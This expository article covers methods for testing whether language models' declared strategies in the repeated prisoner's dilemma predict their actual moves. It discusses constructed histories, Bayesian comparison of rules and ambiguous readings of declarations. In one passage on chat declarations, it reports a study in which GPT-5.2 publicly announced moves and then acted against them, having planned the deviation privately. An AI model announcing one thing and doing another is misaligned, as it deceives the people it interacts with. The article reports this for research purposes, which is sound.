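# Testing language models' declared repeated-game strategies on constructed histories

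## Repeated games, strategies and a model's declared rule

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Economists and biologists have long used the game to study how cooperation lasts between parties who could each gain by defecting. In recent years researchers have also given it to large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can describe the rule it follows, for instance that it cooperates unless its partner has defected twice, but the description may be false. To test the description on constructed histories, the experimenter chooses a partner's moves so that the described rule and other plausible rules prescribe different responses, presents those moves to the model, and compares its responses with those each rule prescribes.

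### The game

In a single round, called the stage game, the two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Many experiments with language models use the payoffs from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
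| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is the better choice whatever the partner does, since it earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that steady cooperation also earns more than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 points a round.

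Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose another round follows with probability δ each time, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects from the start gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good once δ reaches 1/2. In *Playing Against the Machine*, an experiment in which people play against OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) define the general threshold as the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the gap between the highest payoff and the payoff for mutual defection. With their payoffs, the threshold is 0.35, well below the 0.8 chance of another round in their games.

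This argument can fail if both players know which round is the last. A defection in the final round can't be punished later, so each player expects the other to defect there. Because they expect that defection anyway, the threat of it can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning extends to earlier rounds. Experimenters therefore usually keep players uncertain about when the game will end.

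### Histories and strategies

A history is the record of both players' moves in all rounds so far. One round can end in four ways, so there are 4 possible histories after one round, 16 after two and more than a million after ten. A strategy, or rule, specifies how to play after every possible history. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it as a function that takes any history and returns the probability of cooperating in the next round. If the rule involves no randomness, that probability is always 0 or 1.

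The moves a strategy specifies for histories that never occur are often what makes it worthwhile for players to keep to the moves they actually make. If two players both cooperate until the first defection and would then defect for ever, they cooperate in every round and neither ever carries out the punishment. If one player switched to unconditional cooperation, the moves in the game would stay the same, but the other could then earn 5 points a round by defecting.

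A complete strategy also has to supply a next move after an accidental move, including one of the player's own. Game theorists call such a move a tremble. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) simulated trembles by reversing each of their models' chosen moves with probability 0.1.

Play is on the cooperative path as long as neither side has defected. A history is off-path if the players' natural play does not reach it. For players who normally cooperate, that usually means a history with a defection in it. Two rules can prescribe the same moves on the path but very different moves off it, so an observer who sees only unbroken cooperation cannot tell which of the two a player follows.

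### Seven named strategies

Many of the best-known strategies depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities, (p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD), completely describe any of these memory-one strategies. p0 is the probability of cooperating in the opening round. The other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first, so pCD applies when the player cooperated and the partner defected. Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move, is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0).

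The last column of the table supposes that play was on the cooperative path until the partner defected once, and that the partner has cooperated in every round since. (Always defect is the exception, since it leaves the path in round 1.)

| Strategy | Rule | Five probabilities | Reply to a single defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | Cooperate in every round | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperates throughout |
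| Always defect (ALLD) | Defect in every round | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | Goes on defecting |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | Defects once, then cooperates |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | Defects for ever |
| Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) | Defect only when the partner's last two moves were both defections | None | Cooperates throughout |
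| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, otherwise switch | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | Defects for as long as the partner cooperates |
| Forgiver | Defect only after a round in which the partner defected against the player's cooperation | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | Defects once, then cooperates |

In the WSLS entry, the partner's defection leaves the player with 0 points, so the rule switches to D. The partner then cooperates and the player's D earns 5, which counts as a win, so the rule repeats D. Only a round of mutual defection, worth 1 point, brings WSLS back to cooperation. WSLS therefore treats a partner who defects once and then cooperates steadily the same way GRIM does, and TFT treats that partner the same way Forgiver does.

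GRIM punishes forever but needs only one round of memory. Once it has defected, its last move is always D, and its two probabilities of cooperating after its own D are both zero. TF2T does not fit this notation because it depends on the partner's last two moves. Pal and colleagues write two-round rules with 21 probabilities: one for the opening, four for the second round and sixteen for all later rounds.

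Authors name strategies differently, which matters when a model declares its rule by name. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) gives "Tit for Two Tats" as another name for Prober, a quite different rule that opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate to see how the partner reacts.

### How a language model plays

To have a language model play a repeated game, the experimenter describes the game and the past rounds in a text prompt and reads the model's move from its reply. In their simplest prompt, Pal and colleagues listed the points for each combination of choices, reported what both sides chose and earned in the previous round, and asked the model to choose L or R without explaining its choice. L stands for cooperation and R for defection. The neutral letters avoid the terms that textbooks and papers usually use to present the game.

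Other prompts give the model more information. Payne and Alloui-Cros supplied up to twenty rounds of past moves and the chance that the match would end, then asked for reasoning followed by a C or a D. The prompt in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) includes the payoffs and the last ten rounds but never names the game. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) gave their models a log of recent rounds and tested them on it with questions such as which action a player took in round 5. Accuracy was between 80% and 100% on most kinds of question.

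In set-ups like these, the model keeps nothing between requests. The only history it has is the one in the prompt, where an experimenter can write invented moves as easily as real ones.

The same prompt can also produce different replies, so one reply is only a sample. Pal and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 each of five situations fifty times, with its randomness setting at zero. The model cooperated every time in the opening round and after mutual cooperation. It cooperated 13 times after its partner had exploited it, 49 times after it had exploited its partner, and 28 times after mutual defection. These rates correspond to the memory-one strategy (1; 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56), which does not exactly match any rule in the table above.

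### Ways of declaring a rule

A declared rule is the strategy a model says it follows, stated precisely enough to predict its moves. Models usually first give a looser description of a few sentences, which experimenters have obtained at different times.

Before play, Tirapongprasert and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 write a private note on the strategy it intended to follow. They told the model in the prompt that the opponent would never see the note and that the model would never get it back. The note is a real forecast, since the model has no reminder of it when it chooses its moves. The researchers instead inferred strategies from the moves, by replaying each game through a library of known rules, and report no comparison with the notes.

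A model can also declare its rule in conversation with its partner. When Anwar and Georgalos let people chat with GPT-5.2 before a game, 98% of the model's contributions contained an identifiable rule, compared with 21% of the human contributions. About half of the model's contributions stated TFT and 17% stated GRIM. Another 28% made cooperation conditional but were too vague to match any named strategy.

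Chat is a problem because a statement to a partner may serve to influence the partner. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, in six different group games. In a game about diners who split a bill, GPT-5.2 acted against its announcement 96.7% of the time, and in more than nine out of ten of those cases the private plan already contained the deviation. Each announcement covered only one move, and models might follow a rule for a whole game more closely. Still, the result is a reason to prefer declarations that the partner will not read. Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrives at its choice.

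Asking a model for its rule after the game gives weaker evidence than asking beforehand. Fontana and colleagues call such an explanation "only a retrospective justification". A model with the finished game in its prompt can fit a rule to the moves as any onlooker could, and the fit is little evidence of what the model would have done had the game gone differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 reasons, each given along with a move. These are closer to the decision, but each one explains a single choice.

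Program code is the most exact form of declared rule. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write strategies in ordinary language and then used GPT-4o to turn them all into Python functions that take the game's history and return a move. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has the same model write both the strategy and the code, and keeps programs with faulty strategic logic as long as they run. Such code gives a move after every history, so nobody has to guess what the rule implies. But the program plays in the model's place, so these studies show what rules a model can write and leave open whether it would make the same moves itself. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each program can also read its opponent's source code, so a rule can depend on more than the history.

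### The question and the test in outline

Does the declared rule predict the model's moves where other rules would act differently? For human players there is some encouragement. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites experiments in which the mix of strategies that people chose in advance resembled the mix that researchers estimated from round-by-round play. That is a result about groups, however, and two similar mixes do not show that each person's plan matched that person's moves. With language models, the nearest experiments each cover only part of the test, which has five steps:

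1. The model declares its rule, preferably before play and in private.
2. The experimenter makes the declaration exact, so that it gives a move, or a probability of cooperating, after every history that the test will use.
3. The experimenter chooses discriminating histories. After each of them the declared rule and at least one rival prescribe different moves, a rival being another strategy that fits the model's observed play or another reading of its words.
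4. The model meets these histories, either as a finished record in its prompt or live, against a partner who plays a fixed list of moves.
5. The experimenter scores the model's answers against the predictions of the declared rule and of each rival.

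## Why unbroken cooperation cannot reveal a player's rule

Suppose a model declares that it plays tit-for-tat and then cooperates for twenty rounds with a partner who also cooperates every round. Its moves fit tit-for-tat, but they fit always cooperate, grim trigger, tit-for-two-tats and win-stay-lose-shift equally well, so they give no reason to think the model follows tit-for-tat rather than one of the others.

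### Many rules, one record

All five rules open with cooperation, and each prescribes C again in any later round if both players have cooperated in every round before it. ALLC always prescribes C. TFT prescribes it because the partner's last move was C, GRIM because nobody has defected, TF2T because the partner's last two moves were not both defections, and WSLS because the last round earned 3 points. By induction, a player who follows any of the five without error cooperates for as long as the partner does. The rules are therefore observationally equivalent on such a record, meaning that they prescribe the same moves in every situation observed.

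These five are only the rules with familiar names. Every memory-one rule of the form (1; 1, x, y, z) cooperates throughout, whatever the values of x, y and z, and rules with longer memories add many more. A complete rule for a three-round game has to specify a move in 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, and only three of them arise under unbroken cooperation. That leaves eighteen free choices between C and D, so 2¹⁸, or 262,144, deterministic rules produce the same three cooperative moves.

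### What Bayes' rule gives after twenty rounds

A fair comparison has to allow for trembles, which occur with probability γ in each round. A player then cooperates with probability 1 − γ when its rule prescribes C and γ when it prescribes D. The likelihood of a rule is the probability of the observed moves given that rule. For twenty cooperative moves against a cooperative partner, the likelihood is (1 − γ)²⁰ for each of the five rules above and γ²⁰ for always defect.

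Bayes' rule says how an observer should use it:

odds of rule A against rule B afterwards = odds beforehand × (likelihood of A ÷ likelihood of B)

The likelihood ratio of TFT to GRIM is exactly 1. An observer who begins by thinking TFT three times as probable as GRIM will still think so after twenty rounds of cooperation, or two thousand. The same twenty rounds are overwhelming evidence for TFT over ALLD. If γ is 0.05, each cooperative move multiplies the odds of TFT against ALLD by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so twenty moves multiply them by about 4 × 10²⁵.

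After a single defection by the partner, some of the rules prescribe different moves. Suppose the partner defects in round 21, while the player is still cooperating, and then resumes cooperating. In round 22, TFT, GRIM and WSLS prescribe D, while ALLC and TF2T prescribe C. If the player defects in round 22, TFT prescribes C in round 23, but GRIM and WSLS prescribe D again. The table follows an observer who initially considers six rules equally probable, then sees the player defect in round 22 and cooperate in round 23.

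| Rule | Before play | After 20 cooperative rounds | After D in round 22 | After C in round 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 16.7% | 20% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| TFT | 16.7% | 20% | 32.2% | 82.6% |
| GRIM | 16.7% | 20% | 32.2% | 4.3% |
| TF2T | 16.7% | 20% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| WSLS | 16.7% | 20% | 32.2% | 4.3% |
| ALLD | 16.7% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If the player had defected again in round 23, GRIM and WSLS would each have stood at about 49%, and they would have stayed level as long as the partner kept cooperating. So a defection does not separate every pair of rules. The 82.6% figure also depends on which rules the observer considered. If the observer had included Forgiver, which answers a single defection as TFT does, Forgiver and TFT would have ended at about 45% each.

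### Estimating the mix of rules in a population

Economists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models on the game. Romero and Rosokha (2023) describe two general ways to find out what strategies people use: asking them directly and inferring the strategies from their choices. The main tool for inference is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It estimates what share of a population follows each rule.

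The researcher first fixes a list of candidate rules. For each player i and each rule k on the list, the researcher replays the player's games and counts the moves that agree with the rule, m, and the moves that do not, n. The likelihood of that player's moves under that rule is

Pᵢₖ = (1 − γ)ᵐ γⁿ

If a share πₖ of the population follows rule k, the overall probability of player i's moves is Σₖ πₖPᵢₖ. A computer then searches for the tremble probability and the shares, which must add up to 1, that make

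Σᵢ ln(Σₖ πₖPᵢₖ)

as large as possible. Anwar and Georgalos used this version with six rules: ALLD, ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2, a trigger strategy that punishes for two rounds. They estimated tremble probabilities between 9% and 17% for people and around 3% for GPT-5.2.

When nobody defects, the formula gives every cooperative rule on the list the same Pᵢₖ for a given player, so the probability of the player's moves depends only on the combined share of those rules. The method can establish that this combined share is 100%, but not how it divides among TFT, GRIM and the others, because every division fits the data equally well.

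When defections are rare, the estimated shares of each strategy depend on the few players who meet one. For example, only five of a hundred players might ever meet a defection, and the list of candidate strategies might contain only TFT and GRIM. If three of the five resume cooperation when their partner does and the other two never do, the estimate for all hundred will be roughly 60% TFT and 40% GRIM. If one of those three had never resumed cooperation, the figures would be reversed.

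Something close to this happened in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. When people could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, and the estimated share of people playing T2 was 21%, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. For the model, the estimated share of GRIM was 7.5% when there was no chat, 43% when people chatted with it only before the game, and zero when they chatted before every round. Anwar and Georgalos attribute these changes to the different histories that the model's partners led it into, rather than to a change in its strategy.

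### Checking the estimates against people's stated plans

An estimate of players' rules is easier to judge if the players have also said what their rules are. In *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) collected both choices and stated rules from the same people. Participants first played the game normally. In the second part they also specified a plan, which in the basic version consisted of an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They still made every decision themselves, and between games they could see what the plan would have done and revise it. In the third part the plan determined their moves in games played for money, so a careless or false answer could reduce their earnings.

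The researchers then applied the estimation method to the moves and compared the share of players it assigned to each rule with the share in the stated plans. The table gives the results for four of their five treatments and includes only people whose plans were on the list of candidate rules. Players earned 32 or 48 points for mutual cooperation, depending on the treatment, and 25 for mutual defection. The cooperation rates are for the second part of the experiment.

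| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Cooperation rate | TFT: stated / estimated | GRIM: stated / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 59% | 22% / 13% | 42% / 48% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 21% | 12% / 13% | 13% / 10% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 77% | 36% / 13% | 41% / 56% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 53% | 50% / 50% | 22% / 11% |

Chance could explain the difference for most of the estimates. The large miss is TFT in the third row, where the method found about a third of the people who had stated that plan. This treatment also had the most cooperation, so it should provide the least evidence for telling TFT from GRIM. The TFT estimate was closest in the treatment with the longest games, which averaged ten rounds, and where about half of all moves were defections.

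I would not put the whole of the miss down to a shortage of defections, though.

The researchers also ran a thousand simulated experiments for each treatment, with about as many players and games as the real one. Simulated players followed rules on the list but made random errors at the rates estimated from the real data. In the simulations of the most cooperative treatment, the true share of TFT was 11%, the average estimate was 10.8%, and estimates were typically off by about 5 percentage points. A gap of 23 points would be surprising under those assumptions. Some participants may have played differently from their plans.

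One of two conditions that favoured accurate recovery was variety in the histories that players reached. In their best-case simulations, Dal Bó and Fréchette paired players with opponents who cooperated or defected at random. With enough games, the method could recover the rule of even a single player who departed from it by mistake a tenth of the time. An experimenter testing a language model chooses the partner's moves and can make them just as varied.

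The other condition was that the list contain the rules people were using. The researchers repeated the estimation with an older list that lacked suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then copies the partner. In the treatment with the least cooperation, 53% of the stated plans were ALLD and 36% were missing from that list, but the method estimated ALLD's share at 96%. Suspicious tit-for-tat always defects against a partner who keeps defecting, so its players looked like unconditional defectors. Adding rules to a list can also change the estimated shares. In the most cooperative treatment, GRIM fell from 57% to 46% when the list gained several rules that tolerate one or two defections before punishing.

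### How people read an ambiguous record

People who infer a rule by reading a record, without using statistics, face the same problem. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) showed 46 participants nine records of ten-round games and asked them to draw the rule that had most likely produced one player's moves. Each drawing had up to five states, each with its own move, and arrows showing which state followed depending on the opponent's last move. Participants earned $2 for each round their drawing reproduced in one randomly chosen record.

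Participants did well when the record pointed to one simple rule. Forty of the 46 drew ALLC for a player who kept cooperating through several defections. In another record, the opponent defected from round 4 to the end and the player defected from round 5 to the end. GRIM and TFT both fit this record because the opponent never returned to cooperation, so the player never had a chance to forgive. A rule that cooperates four times and then defects regardless also fits. Twenty-one participants drew GRIM, 11 drew TFT and one drew a counting rule. On a record that fitted only GRIM and counting to four, 23 drew GRIM and 4 drew the counting rule.

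Participants preferred punishment rules to counting rules more clearly than they preferred harsh punishment to mild. When only GRIM and TFT fitted, the split was 18 to 12, which could easily be chance. The payment scheme may also have contributed, since participants earned an extra $5 if their drawing exactly matched someone else's, which rewarded them for choosing whatever rule they thought others would find obvious. Either way, the record itself gave no reason to prefer GRIM. When a model's transcript fits several rules, an experimenter can similarly settle on whichever one comes to mind most readily.

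### When several rules fit and when none does

Records of language models' play contain many ambiguous games, such as the fully cooperative ten-round games that Pal and colleagues recorded. They also contain much play that fits no standard rule. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play ten-round games against copies of themselves, which gave 20,000 records, each listing one player's moves. They mainly wanted to know whether multiplying all the payoffs by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000, would change the models' behaviour, which in theory it should not. They also compared each record with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS to see which strategies the play resembled.

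For every round, the comparison finds the move that each rule prescribes given the history that actually occurred, and checks whether the model made that move. A rule matches only if it prescribes the model's move in all ten rounds, so one rule, several or none may match. If both players cooperate in every round, the matching rules are ALLC, TFT and WSLS, and Han and colleagues write that "no method, learned or otherwise, can separate them from that evidence".

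At the larger payoff scales, 3.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's records matched exactly one rule, compared with 72.1% of Qwen3 235B's records at the two smallest scales. The other models fell in between. In a larger set of 24,000 records, which includes a sixth model, roughly 23% matched one rule, 17% matched several and 60% matched none.

When several rules or none fitted a record, a small neural network trained on simulated games supplied the label. When several fitted, it almost always chose ALLC, so those labels reflect how the network broke ties, much as the drawings of GRIM reflected the leanings of human participants. When none fitted, it chose the rule that the play most resembled. In the larger set, 94.6% of all TFT labels and 97.1% of all WSLS labels came from records that no rule fitted. A chart of these labels would therefore seem to show a good deal of TFT, though hardly any of the play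 labelled TFT follows that rule exactly. Han and colleagues accordingly treat the labels as describing which rule the play resembles.

Even a single match can misidentify a player's rule, because the list did not include GRIM. Suppose a GRIM player's partner defects in round 5 and in every round after that. The player defects from round 6 onwards, which is also what TFT prescribes, and none of the other three rules fits. The lookup would return TFT as the only match, even though the player would have kept defecting if its partner had returned to cooperation.

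A record that matches no rule is also ambiguous. A player who follows TFT but trembles in 5% of rounds gets through ten rounds without a slip only about 60% of the time, so exact matching would reject about two in five such records. The prompt also announced that the game would last ten rounds, and a model that played TFT but defected against a cooperative partner in the last round would match nothing on the list. Depending on the model and the payoff scale, play departed from the nearest standard rule in an average of about 0.3 to 2.2 moves out of ten.

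Constructed histories help most directly when several rules fit the record, because they supply the situations it lacks. If no rule fits, further defections by the partner will mostly produce more moves that no rule on the list predicts. The researcher then has to allow for trembles, try rules with probabilities or longer memories, or consider that the model may not follow a stable rule. The model's declaration can also add a candidate that the standard list lacks.

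## Turning a declared sentence into an exact rule

Suppose a model says it will "cooperate unless betrayed twice". To check this, a tester needs a definite move for every history in the test, but the sentence fits at least four different rules. The two betrayals may need to be consecutive or may be counted over the whole game, and the punishment may be a single defection or defection for the rest of the game.

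### Four readings of one sentence

Game theorists often write such rules as automata. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), an automaton has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Always cooperate needs one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the partner's last move selects between them.

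All four readings of "betrayed twice" can use the same three states. The player starts in Clear, where it cooperates. A first betrayal leads to Warned, where the player still cooperates, and a second leads to Punishing, where it defects. The table shows which state follows each move by the partner.

| Reading | From Clear (plays C) | From Warned (plays C) | From Punishing (plays D) |
|---|---|---|---|
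| In a row, punished once (TF2T) | C: Clear; D: Warned | C: Clear; D: Punishing | C: Clear; D: Punishing |
| In a row, punished for ever | C: Clear; D: Warned | C: Clear; D: Punishing | Punishing after either move |
| In total, punished once | C: Clear; D: Warned | C: Warned; D: Punishing | Clear after either move |
| In total, punished for ever | C: Clear; D: Warned | C: Warned; D: Punishing | Punishing after either move |

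If the partner defects in round 3 and cooperates in round 4, a player who counts betrayals in a row is back in Clear by round 5. A player who counts them in total stays in Warned, however many cooperative rounds follow. Under "in total, punished once", the count resets to zero after the punishment.

"Punished once" describes TF2T slightly loosely. If the partner defects again during the punishing round, the partner's last two moves are still both defections, so TF2T defects again. But a defection against a player who is also defecting might not count as a betrayal. That reading gives a fifth rule, which counts betrayals in a row but always returns from Punishing to Clear.

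Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, uses "partial automaton" for a machine with some transitions missing and "completion" for a version with all of them filled in. The declared sentence specifies both transitions from Clear and the one from Warned to Punishing after a second betrayal. It leaves out the transition from Warned when the partner cooperates and the transitions from Punishing after each of the partner's two moves. The missing transition from Warned can lead to Clear or back to Warned, but not to Punishing, because punishing at that point would contradict the sentence. Each of the other two can lead to any of the three states. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 completions without adding any states.

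In one of Ben-Porath's proofs, the gaps are harmless because play against the given opponent never reaches them. They are also harmless when a model's partner always cooperates, because all 18 completions then prescribe C in every round.

Most of the 18 are odd rules that few people would describe as "cooperate unless betrayed twice". The four in the table are natural readings, and an experimenter should keep all of them as candidates. Rubinstein measures a machine's complexity by its number of states, and each of the four needs three, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one. TF2T is the only one with a well-known name, but that is weak evidence that the model meant it. The experimenter can tell the four apart later by choosing suitable partner moves.

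Starting from unbroken cooperation, all four readings prescribe C after the partner's first defection and D immediately after two defections in a row. A model that does otherwise has departed from its declaration under every reading, unless the move was a tremble.

### What else a declaration leaves open

"Cooperate unless betrayed twice" at least implies a cooperative opening, but "I copy my partner's last move" fits both ordinary tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating, and suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting.

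A declared sentence more often leaves out how long the punishment lasts. It could last one round, forever, or any number of rounds in between, and each length makes a different rule. Rubinstein gives the example of a player who punishes a defection for three rounds and then returns to cooperation. The machine for this rule needs four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment. When Anwar and Georgalos classified the rules that people and GPT-5.2 stated in chat, they used a separate label for rules that didn't state the punishment.

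If the players know which round is the last, it may be unclear whether the declaration is meant to cover it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* asked three models for strategies in three group dilemmas of known length, using words such as "selfish" in some prompts and "altruistic" or "prosocial" in others. Strategies from the selfish prompts almost always defected in the final round, whichever model wrote them. Among the other strategies, only those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed a strong tendency to do so, and only in two of the games. A cooperative tone is therefore a poor guide to the last move. The experimenter can ask the model about the final round or keep the length of the game unknown.

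A declared strategy may also leave out the probabilities needed to test it. One program in the same study, written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, begins with a summary that describes "a strong bias toward cooperation". The code always cooperates if at least half of the other players cooperated in the previous round. Below that level, it cooperates with a probability of 70%, 40% or 25%, depending on how many cooperated. These probabilities can't be inferred from the summary, and without them a tester can't tell whether three defections in ten are too many.

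### Plans of action and full strategies

Declarations seldom cover what the model will do after it defects unprovoked. A player who intends to cooperate has little reason to plan for that case, but in game theory a strategy has to include a move for it.

*Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) argues that game theorists describe a strategy as a plan of action but use the concept in a way that doesn't fit that description. A small game in Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (2001) shows the difference. Player 1 moves first and can choose B, which ends the game, or A. After A, player 2 can end the game or choose C, and after C player 1 chooses between E and F. "Play B" is a complete plan for player 1, because the choice between E and F will never come up. But a formal strategy must also specify that choice, so B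 with E and B with F are two different strategies.

Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that the extra entry can be interpreted as the other player's belief about what player 1 would do if player 1 strayed from the plan. They add that this interpretation makes it awkward to speak of choosing a strategy, since people do not normally choose what others believe about them. Declarations have the same problem, because a model can report what it intends to do, but when it is asked what it would do after a move it never intended to make, its answer is closer to a prediction about itself.

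In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most histories are of this kind. If a player follows a deterministic plan without error, the partner's moves determine the whole history. After ten rounds, such a player can reach only 1,024 of the more than one million possible histories.

The machines in the table change state only in response to the partner, so they express plans of action. To use one after the player's own slip, the experimenter has to assume that the slip changes nothing. For some rules, this assumption changes the prescribed move. Rubinstein's two-state machine for grim trigger cooperates as long as the partner does. The memory-one version, (1; 1, 0, 0, 0), also defects forever after the player's own defection. Suppose a player defects by accident in round 5 against a partner who has always cooperated. In round 6 the two-state machine prescribes C and the memory-one rule prescribes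 D, although the two would never have differed without the accident.

"Cooperate unless betrayed twice" is also ambiguous about retaliation. If the model defects unprovoked in round 5 and the partner retaliates in round 6, the word "betrayed" suggests that the retaliation does not count, but a rule that counts all the partner's defections would include it.

Such cases can easily arise in a test, because an experimenter who writes the record of past rounds can attribute to the model a defection it would never have made. If the model's declared strategy doesn't cover that situation, neither C nor D violates the strategy. The experimenter can ask the model beforehand to specify what it would do, or leave the move out of the score, but cannot count the move as a violation.

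### Follow-up questions and forms

The cheapest way to fill the gaps is to ask. For "betrayed twice", three questions would cover the three missing transitions:

- After one betrayal, does the count go back to zero if the partner cooperates?
- After you have punished the partner and it cooperated in that round, do you keep punishing, start a new count at zero or start it at one?
- What if the partner defected in that round?

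Asking "Do you mean two in a row?" encourages the model to say yes, while a question that lists the alternatives at least gives it a choice. The answers may also reveal a longer punishment, which would need extra states.

On a form, a player enters a move for each of a list of histories. The basic five-entry form in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment leaves little room for misunderstanding, but it can't express any of the four readings, because each needs more than one round of memory. A 21-entry form, which covers two rounds of memory, could express the two readings that count betrayals in a row. It still couldn't express the two that count total betrayals, because the first betrayal may have happened any number of rounds earlier.

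Ben-Porath notes that some strategies are intuitively simple but need unlimited recall. A model that follows one of these strategies but has to complete a two-round form will declare a different rule. The experimenter could instead ask for a move after every possible sequence of partner moves, but in a ten-round game that takes 1,023 entries. A form that lists only the histories in the test is more practical, but it shows them to the model in advance.

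### When the questions create the rule

A model may have no rule for betrayals ten rounds apart until someone asks about them. It will probably answer anyway, and the answer will look as definite as a description of an existing rule. If the answer stays in the prompt while the model plays, the model can follow it like an instruction. A match between the answer and the model's moves would then show that the model can follow a rule it has just written, but would be weak evidence of how it would have played without the questions.

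The strategy prompt in the study of hundreds of agents includes such a question, telling the model to handle edge cases and asking, "What do you do in the first round, last round, etc.?" The researchers attributed the selfish strategies' final defections to the usual last-round reasoning. That is plausible, but the question may also have prompted some models to add a special rule for the last round. Comparing these strategies with others written without the question would help show how much the question contributed.

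Experimenters can limit the problem by collecting the model's free declaration first and leaving it unchanged. They can then ask each follow-up question several times, in separate conversations. If six of ten answers are "in a row" and four are "in total", the model probably has no settled reading, and the experimenters should keep both as candidates. The model should play in a new conversation that contains none of the answers. Experimenters can also score the original sentence separately from the details that the questions added, since only the sentence was the model's unprompted account of its rule.

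### Program code

A strategy written in code specifies a move in every case, but someone still has to translate the declaration into code. The two main studies that have done this with language models handled faulty translations differently.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote prisoner's dilemma strategies in words, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Each combination of model, instruction and prompt style produced 25 strategies, for a total of 450. GPT-4o turned all of them into code, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison between models. When a program had a bug, the researchers corrected it by hand if they thought the intention was clear. Otherwise they deleted the strategy and generated a new one.

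That was reasonable for their study of how populations of such strategies would fare, but it would suit a test of declarations less well. Correction by hand relies on the researchers' own reading of the words, and deletion may remove the vaguest declarations, which most need examining.

The study of hundreds of agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and each model turned its own descriptions into code. The researchers checked that every program had valid syntax and ran without error on a sample of histories. When a program failed, they discarded the code and had the model write it again from the same description. This is the better procedure for testing a declaration, because the declaration stays fixed. Failures were rare among the 9,216 strategies. The researchers did not correct strategic errors, because they wanted to capture what the models really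 produce.

Neither procedure would reliably catch a program that runs without error but implements the wrong reading. For "betrayed twice", one programmer might count all the partner's defections and defect whenever there are at least two, which is the reading "in total, punished for ever". Another might check whether the partner's last two moves were both defections, which gives TF2T. Both programs run without error, and each programmer has chosen a reading without reporting the choice.

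Summaries can also leave out what matters most. One of GPT-5.4 Mini's programs defects for the rest of the game after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the other players cooperated, but the summary at the start of the program mentions "cooldowns after low-cooperation rounds", which sounds temporary.

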